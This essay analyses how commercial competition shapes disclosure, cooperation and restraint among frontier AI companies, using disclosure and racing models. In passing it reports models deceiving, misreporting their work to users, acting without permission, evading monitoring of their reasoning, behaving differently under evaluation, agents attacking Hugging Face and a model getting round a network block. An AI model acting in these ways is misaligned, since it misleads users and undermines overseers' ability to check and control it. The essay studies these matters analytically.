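# Corporate transparency and cooperation on risk under commercial incentives in frontier AI

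## What AI companies disclose, how they cooperate, and why it can cost them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies publish reports on the dangers of their models and have promised governments that they will look for those dangers before release. They also compete for customers, capital and staff. People who study the industry disagree about how far the companies can keep these promises while competing.

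Suppose a company finds, a few weeks before a launch, that its new model behaves dangerously. It can publish the finding, delay the model, warn its rivals, combine these, or say nothing and ship. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in September 2026, with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI dropped the release. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said, as quoted by Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. (Alignment is the work of making a system do what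 people intend.)

Some of the trade-off OpenAI faced is visible from outside, though the test results are self-reported. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, launched a new model the day the news came out, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But releasing GPT-6.1 Astra also carried a legal risk. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a release with known faults would presumably have helped his case. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than its place in the market.

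### Four acts that "transparency" runs together

OpenAI withheld a model and told a newspaper why, but a company can do either without the other. Discussions of corporate responsibility in AI often conflate four kinds of action, although each has different drawbacks for the company: disclosure to the public, disclosure to governments or evaluators, cooperation between rivals, and restraint, such as withholding a model.

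Disclosure is information that a company chooses to publish or hand over. Verification is a check by someone outside the company that the information is true and complete. Companies make public disclosures mostly through two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

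System cards can include findings that reflect badly on a company's own model. In the card for GPT-6.2, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI stated that the new Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI disclosed these problems but released the model anyway. The second problem sounds similar to the one that had stopped GPT-6.1, and readers can't tell from the two announcements how much had improved in between.

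*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual objections to disclosure: it can expose trade secrets, personal information and security holes, and reporting duties can slow a company down. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that publishes a weakness may help attackers harm its competitors' customers as well as its own. Plaintiffs can also use published findings as evidence against the company.

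Outsiders cannot easily tell these reasons for silence apart. Companies usually say little about their training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that they have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and model security. The same silence can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Bommasani and colleagues argue that industry norms are still so immature that companies could disclose a good deal more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets.

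Disclosure to governments or evaluators reaches fewer people than public disclosure, so secrets are safer and attackers learn less. A company might give a government institute access to a model before launch, or host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The main drawback for the company is delay, because it has to hold the launch while testers use the model. The testers may also find a problem. The public, though, has to take the result on trust. Bommasani and colleagues would often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm from a technology.

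In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all three then at OpenAI, say that companies cooperate when each keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, expecting the others to do the same. They still compete over everything else. Companies can also cooperate more simply by warning each other about particular dangers, which is valuable because jailbreaks carry over from model to model. But a company that gives a warning shows a competitor where its own product is weak, and may get nothing back. Competition law also complicates cooperation, because it exists to stop rivals from colluding at consumers' expense, and an agreement to hold back products could look like collusion.

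Restraint means delaying or withholding a model, and its main disadvantage for a company is lost time to market. Askell and colleagues explain that time can matter because the first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce data, hardware and researchers before its competitors. They add that this advantage may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear, and have done better than the pioneers in some industries.

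OpenAI says that caution slows it down. Its policy statement of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its precautions from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the statement, reports that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, in what it calls safety cases, and accepts later releases as a result. The summary also reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got round a network block on 20 September.

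A company can also keep a model for its own use. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models may never reach the public, and Anthropic added that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk. An unreleased model can still help its makers with research, so withholding it costs the company less than the full value of the lost sales. It also protects the public less than not building the model would.

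### Why profit and the public interest can part

Markets reward safety under some conditions. Askell and colleagues describe the textbook case, in which the company knows how safe its product is, and buyers also know and care. Buyers then pay less for a dangerous product or don't buy it at all. Accidents also damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and fines. A company that looks far enough ahead will therefore spend on safety out of self-interest, but two things can prevent this.

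A negative externality is a harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, so the price does not reflect it. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts buy to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, where the defendants bear the harm from its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual imagery that someone makes with an AI system without the consent of the victim, who is not a customer.

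Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million in expected harm, but the company would bear only $5 million of that harm through lost sales, damages and fines. A company that counts only its profit will skip the safeguard, although the expected net benefit to the world is $40 million. More generally, let C be the cost of the safeguard, H the expected harm it prevents, and s the share of that harm the company would bear. The profit-seeking company buys the safeguard if C < sH, while the public wants it whenever C < H, so the company won't buy safeguards that cost between sH and H.

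A company is likely to bear only a small share of the cost of the largest harms, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they could pay.

The other problem is that AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists information that developers often keep to themselves, including which data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders can't easily find this out by building their own copy, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If buyers can't tell which product is safer, they can't choose to pay more for it, and the company that spent more on safety earns nothing extra for it.

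The two problems make each other worse. Liability law is a standard remedy for externalities because it makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. But a victim has to trace the harm to something the company did, which is difficult when the company's risk management is not public. In the terms above, secrecy lowers s. Customers, courts and regulators all need this information before they can penalize carelessness, which is the strongest reason to treat disclosure as more than a courtesy.

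Even a complete and truthful system card can mislead, because the company does not know everything about its model. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

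The size of the gap between profit and public interest in practice is a matter of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes anonymous remarks on both sides. One expert expected market pressure to push firms into releases even when they know internally that outsized harms are likely. Another remark was that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. These are opinions, but the incentive described in the second is real, because a company whose accident brings regulation on the whole industry bears part of the loss itself. Askell and colleagues also use the profit-only company as a worst case and warn against taking it too literally. The people who run and staff these companies care about other things too, and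 treating them as if they did not may help to make that true.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments first tried to narrow the gap by asking for promises. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law required it to make. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight such commitments to the Biden administration. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies undertook to:

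1. test models for misuse, societal risks and national security risks, with outside experts as well as staff;
2. work toward sharing information on dangers, and on attempts to defeat safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
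6. publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The qualifications in the 2023 pledge matter as much as the list of commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Under the sixth commitment, companies report their tests for dangerous capabilities only so far as these are "responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself. The introduction mentions a duty to make products safe before launch, but the companies do not promise in any of the eight commitments to delay or withhold a model that fails its tests.

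Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit where they discuss safety. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said the forum might let companies pass on safety information that competitors normally could not share, though he wondered whether a body the companies fund was in the spirit of the pledge.

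The Frontier AI Safety Commitments introduced a promise of restraint. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could do that. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), updated in February 2025, records that more companies signed later.

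The Seoul text also has an exception. Companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, companies are to give fuller details to trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". So a company can disclose some information privately instead of publicly, and its reason can be commercial. The clause names no one other than the company to decide what is disproportionate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this limit at the time, and quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI risk, as saying that regulation would have to accompany the pledge.

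It is unclear whether either pledge would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks, and those thresholds are for severe risks. The version of OpenAI's framework tabulated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It does not cover misreporting work to users or exceeding the scope of a task. To its credit, OpenAI seems to have applied a further release standard, but outsiders have less basis for holding the company to it. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their written promises, and governments have continued to collect new ones. The most recent is the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

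There are three competing explanations for this record. The first is that openness and caution are good for business, because accidents are ruinous and trust wins customers, so a company that shelves a faulty model is acting in its own interest. The second is that competition weakens restraint even if the people in charge are sincere, so delays will shrink as rivals catch up and the stakes grow. The third and most suspicious is that voluntary pledges mainly serve reputation and influence, and that much of what companies announce is safetywashing, meaning words or acts that make a company look safer without lowering any risk. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is compatible with all three. Their proponents disagree about whether companies keep promises that have begun to hurt their business, and so whether a pledge can be a costly signal, meaning an act whose burden a company without the stated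 intentions would not accept. They also disagree about whether companies report their own accidents fully, whether rivals share information when doing so harms them, and whether an evaluator chosen by a company can contradict it. These disagreements rest on a broader one about whether customers and owners reward caution enough, or whether only the law can make up the difference.

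## The case that openness and caution pay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that a frontier AI company can be careful and open, stay in business, and lead its competitors to do the same. He calls this the "race to the top". TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported an early form of the argument in 2024, that the way Anthropic competed in the market would push other companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described two aims: proving that a careful AI developer can also do well as a business, and getting AI companies to compete over safety.

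### Customers, staff and rivals

The argument begins with businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue and want predictable models. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were companies that cared whether the model behaved predictably and avoided making up facts. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a talk at Stanford's business school that safety and sales had until recently been "100% in alignment", because businesses don't want a model that invents more facts or gives harmful answers (McDowell, 2026).

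Some support for this comes from outside the company. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Kahn nevertheless attributed Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, above all at writing code. Amodei told Kahn that he thinks selling to businesses gives a company better incentives than selling to consumers. Consumer apps tend to earn money from users' attention through advertising, which gives their makers a reason to make them addictive.

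Accidents also give companies a selfish reason to be cautious. An accident can lead to lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation, and it can delay an AI company's work, as happened when OpenAI halted training for 11 days in September 2026. Two months earlier, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

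Recruitment has a larger part in the latest version of the argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they often work without coordination.

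Daniela Amodei gave two examples in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She said corporate customers chose Claude, Anthropic's model, for its guardrails, so competitors had to offer them too. She also said competitors started teams for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, after job candidates interested in the field told them they would be more likely to join if such a team existed. Both stories come from Anthropic, and competitors may have had other reasons, such as wanting to fix faults in their models. But the mechanism is plausible, since experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily change employers.

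Amodei accepts that caution can lose money. In October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to hold back the Mythos models, which could be dangerous in the hands of hackers. Anthropic had them in February and released them generally in June, after it built stronger safeguards. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So his claim is that a careful company can absorb such losses and still compete, and that its example changes what other companies do.

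This claim is easier to defend than "safety pays", but it depends on the company wanting something besides profit. If competitors copy a safety practice, the company that introduced it loses a selling point. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose his, but a company interested only in profit would want them to keep the reason quiet.

The strategy also works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei answered that these were ordinary business. But a company can justify almost any investment as a way to stay in front, and outsiders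 cannot tell from the theory when it has spent too much on leading and too little on the safety that the lead was meant to serve.

### Why silence should count against a company

The Amodeis argue from what they have seen at one company, but economists have a more general argument for expecting companies to be open. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know the quality of their products will reveal it even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling because the sellers with the best products stop keeping quiet first, followed by those with the next best, and so on.

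Suppose many AI companies each know their own model's safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A company can publish its score for free or say nothing. It cannot lie, because anyone can check the score. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

If every company is silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A company with a score of 90 can get 90 by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. But now buyers know that a silent company must be somewhere between 0 and 50, and they pay only 25 for its product. The companies between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing too, and the process repeats:

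| Scores of the silent companies | Price buyers pay a silent company | Companies that now gain by publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | above 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | above 12.5 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | above 6.25 |

Let t be the highest score among the silent companies. Buyers pay each silent company t/2, but the company that scores t could get t by publishing, so it gains by publishing whenever t is above 0. Only a company that scores 0 has nothing to gain, so buyers correctly treat silence as a score of 0. Real buyers and sellers don't need to go through these rounds if they can work out where the process ends.

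Unravelling could explain why a company publishes unflattering results, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than an earlier model at evading some monitoring. If customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing, the company benefits from publishing even a mediocre result, and a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary.

AI companies have not become nearly this open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented an index that scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 points out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The researchers concluded that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, "rather than industry-wide incentives". This is only a rough test of the theory, because the index also covers subjects such as energy use, which many buyers probably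 ignore when they choose a model. Still, if buyers treated silence as harshly as the theory requires, the lowest-scoring companies would probably disclose more than they do.

### Where the unravelling stops

The proof depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for frontier AI. One is that disclosure is free. A company that publishes its test results may give away trade secrets, help attackers or supply evidence to people who sue it. Suppose these costs come to c, in the same units as the price. A company with score t now gets t − c if it publishes. Let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. All companies below it stay silent, so buyers pay them t/2, and

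t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If the cost of publishing, c, is 10, companies that score below 20 stay silent. A company that scores 30 publishes and keeps 20, which is more than the 10 that buyers pay a silent company. A company that scores 15 would keep only 5 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 10. If c is 50 or more, no company gains by publishing.

A modest drawback to disclosure can therefore keep the least safe companies silent, and those are the ones the public most needs to know about. Whether a government should force them to disclose depends partly on what the drawback is. Silence prevents some harm if publication would help attackers, but if the company is avoiding damages it would owe to people it has injured, silence just leaves those people uncompensated.

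Another assumption is that every company has something to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is much weaker evidence of a bad result when some companies may have no information. Suppose 10 out of 100 companies have not tested their models. Buyers can't tell which ones, and the untested models are on average as safe as the rest, so they would average 50. The other companies then publish if they score above about 24. Roughly 22 companies score below that and stay silent, and their average is 12. The 32 silent companies therefore average (10 × 50 + 22 × 12) / 32, or about 24, so a company at 24 gains nothing by publishing. If half the companies have no results, the threshold for publishing rises to about 41.

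A company that hides bad test results can pass for one that has not tested. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives companies a reason to test, because they can publish good results and hide bad ones. A law that requires companies to publish every result but does not require them to test can backfire by removing that reason. Good and bad results then balance out on average, so a company that tests pays for the tests without raising the price it can expect. A law that aims to inform the public has to require both testing and publication.

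The assumption that companies can't lie may be the most important. If nobody can check a safety score, every company will claim 100. Buyers will ignore the claims and pay everyone 50, and a company at 90 will have no way to stand out. Outsiders can only partly check system cards. They can rerun some tests on a released model, but they can't see what happened during its training or which results the company left out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend "trust but verify", with independent checks of companies' safety claims.

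Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a way to supply the missing checks. He wants them to examine how companies train models as well as the finished products, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

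Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious when information is withheld, and people may not be. Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, tested this by sending out 12,301 job applications that varied in what they disclosed about the applicant's degree classification, the overall grade of a university degree. If the theory were right, employers would treat applicants who left out the grade as if they had the lowest one. The results did not support the theory, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021). But an employer may skim an application in seconds, while a bank about to spend millions on an AI system can ask for the missing documents. Large corporate customers probably behave more as the theory assumes than these employers did, and individual chatbot users less so.

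Talking about safety can also frighten customers. Fortune (2026) offered Amodei a lesson from the airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. They even avoided pictures of mountains, night flying and large bodies of water, which might remind people of crashes. Pan Am was an exception in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. According to an aviation security expert, this finally convinced the whole industry to drop the word "safe". Passengers can accept this silence because regulators license airlines and investigate crashes, but AI buyers have much less oversight of that kind to rely on.

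A company may not know which facts would please its audience. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives this as a reason for companies to withhold information. For instance, a hospital might welcome the news that a model refuses many questions about viruses, while a vaccine laboratory might choose another company's model. If the company can't tell which kind of customer is reading, it may prefer to publish nothing about refusals.

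### Harm that buyers do not pay for

Even if disclosure were free, complete and verified, and buyers read every word, they would still pay only for what they care about. Suppose one score measures how well a model protects its buyer, and another how well it protects everybody else. Company A's model scores 80 for buyers and 20 for others, while Company B's scores 70 for buyers and 95 for others. Buyers who consider only their own interests would knowingly pay 80 for A's model and 70 for B's, so disclosure would solve the information problem but not the externality.

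Safeguards that protect other people can make a product worse for the buyer. Constantin reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this in sales pitches against the company. Amodei also said that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Anthropic's sales figures reflect the loss of a biologist who switches to another model, but not the protection those blocks may have given other people.

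Daniela Amodei's account of the Mythos delay has the same structure. Customers wanted the model, and the company asked them to wait while its partners repaired security holes the model could have exploited. She called this uncomfortable, and told her Stanford audience that the tension between safety and revenue is now "about time". Her examples of alignment between the two, such as fewer invented facts, all involved problems that customers notice. Delaying a product to protect strangers is a different kind of caution, and its reward has to come from somewhere other than the customer.

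Staff may give companies an incentive to be careful. A researcher who turns down a higher salary to work for a careful company is in effect giving up money for the safety of strangers, so Amodei's argument about recruitment applies where his argument about customers does not. Staff also see more than buyers do. But the effect is strongest for things a candidate can ask about in an interview, such as whether the company has an interpretability team. It is harder to find out whether managers will listen to that team a week before a launch.

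People who hold that caution pays also reply that liability, regulation and public anger can make a company bear the harm it does to others. The $10 million safeguard in the earlier example would pay for itself if courts or regulators raised the company's share of the harm from a tenth to more than a fifth. Amodei does not expect the market to do this alone. He writes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and the overall pace of AI development.

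The reply assumes that someone can trace the harm to the company that caused it, that the company can afford to pay, and that the rules are in place before the harm occurs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Public anger has to fall on the company at fault to encourage caution. If one company's accident turns people against AI in general, careful companies suffer for its mistake, and the careless one escapes some of the consequences. Careful companies then have a good reason to want binding rules for everyone, but the threat of a backlash does less to discipline careless companies, which need it most.

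Tougher liability also raises the cost of disclosure, because published test results can help people who sue. If it raised c from 10 to 25 in the example above, all companies below 50 would stay silent, instead of only those below 20. The same law would give a company more reason to be careful but less reason to disclose what it found. A legal duty to publish, if enforced, removes the option of staying silent. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted in January, Amodei argued for starting with transparency legislation that applies to every frontier AI company.

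## The case that competition weakens restraint

An AI company's leaders may want to be careful and still cut corners because they have rivals. If their company spends three extra months testing a model and its competitors don't, customers and staff may move to the competitors, and the public ends up with less carefully tested models anyway. Every company can reason this way, so all of them may test less than any of them would like. OpenAI warned in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

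If this view is right, putting better people in charge would not be enough. Askell and colleagues call the situation a collective action problem, in which everyone involved would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some of these problems benefit the public, as when a price war hurts companies but lowers prices for their customers. A race to cut safeguards, however, can hurt both the companies and the public.

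### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to be cautious or to rush. The table shows their payoffs, first ignoring accidents and then including expected accident costs. Each company's expected accident cost is 2 if only one of them rushes and 2.5 if both do.

| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs to A and B, ignoring accidents | Payoffs to A and B, counting accidents |
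| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Rushes | Cautious | 4 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| Cautious | Rushes | 0 and 4 | −2 and 2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 1 and 1 | −1.5 and −1.5 |

If we ignore accidents, A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true of B, so both rush and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, and neither do inspections on their own, because A would rush even if it were certain that B was cautious.

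With accident costs included, if B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and only 2 from rushing, so it prefers caution. If B rushes, A gets −1.5 from rushing and −2 from caution, so it rushes too. The game is now a stag hunt, in which both companies do best if both are cautious, and each has reason to rush only if it fears the other will.

A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be cautious. If that probability is p, A expects 3p − 2(1 − p) from caution and 2p − 1.5(1 − p) from rushing, so caution is better if p is above one third. A company will therefore rush if it is 25% confident that its rival will be cautious, but not if it is 50% confident. Inspections can now change A's choice, because they can raise p.

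Askell and colleagues use a general version of this table to identify five conditions that make cooperation easier:

1. each company is more confident that the others will cooperate;
2. they all gain more if everyone cooperates;
3. a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't;
4. a company gains less by taking advantage of the others' caution;
5. they all lose more if nobody cooperates.

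Small changes in the payoffs can matter a lot. For example, if a government contract reduced the loss of a lone cautious company from 2 to 1.6, A would need only about 9% confidence in B instead of 33%. Trust can also reinforce itself, since a company that sees a rival trusting it more has reason to trust the rival more in return, and distrust can grow in the same way.

Askell and colleagues admit that real caution comes in degrees, and that companies may disagree about what counts as breaking an agreement. A company could also spend too little on safety without realising it. A rival that noticed might take this for bad faith and respond by rushing.

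### How much safety teams give up

The two-company game allows only caution or rushing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Their model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
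- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

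Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

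s = μ/(en).

If this is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, they choose s = 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to choose a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's level, s. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead chooses complete safety. Anthropic's policy has followed a similar logic since February 2026, when the company withdrew its pledge to pause and said it would no longer pause without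 a significant lead.

In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. Teams with low capability then take the largest risks, because they have little else to win with. Working out the model's formulas for a few examples gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
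| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill over risk-taking. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, information can too. When two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know nothing, neither thinks it worth cutting safety. But if they learn each other's capabilities, three times out of four they find they are less than 1 apart, and the leader then cuts safety to stay ahead. The danger doesn't always grow with the amount of information. In the second row, where enmity is lower, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability.

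### What openness does to a race

In this model, openness about capabilities increases the risk, but openness about safeguards can reduce it. Suppose that in the two-company game, with accidents included in the payoffs, B chooses first and A can see its choice. A will match what B does, so B gets 3 if it is cautious and −1.5 if it rushes, and it therefore chooses caution. This depends on A being able to check, since B could otherwise claim to be cautious and rush. It also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where A rushes whatever B does.

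System cards mix information about a model's safeguards with information about its capabilities. A company could tell rivals and outside evaluators much about its safeguards without publishing how close it is to its next breakthrough. But it can't separate the two completely, because nobody can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough without knowing how dangerous the model is.

Later work also makes the danger of revealing capabilities look less general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In this model, revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, and states that find they are far apart in capability compete less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reviews such models and reports that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk except in very hostile races where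 cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI development at full speed. When the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies can race, or they can "pace" by slowing down to let safety research keep up.

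The companies' choice depends on the size of the shared risk. Let λ be the risk of disaster per unit of time from racing, treated as constant, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies make more money by racing, even after allowing for disaster, and permanent pacing can't last.
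- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles the stag hunt, since both companies prefer to pace but will race if they expect the other to. In the low range, λ is low only relative to what the companies could earn, and they count only their own lost profits, so a risk that is intolerable to everyone else could still fall there. Even at higher risks, a leader may keep racing if safety research has already fallen far behind.

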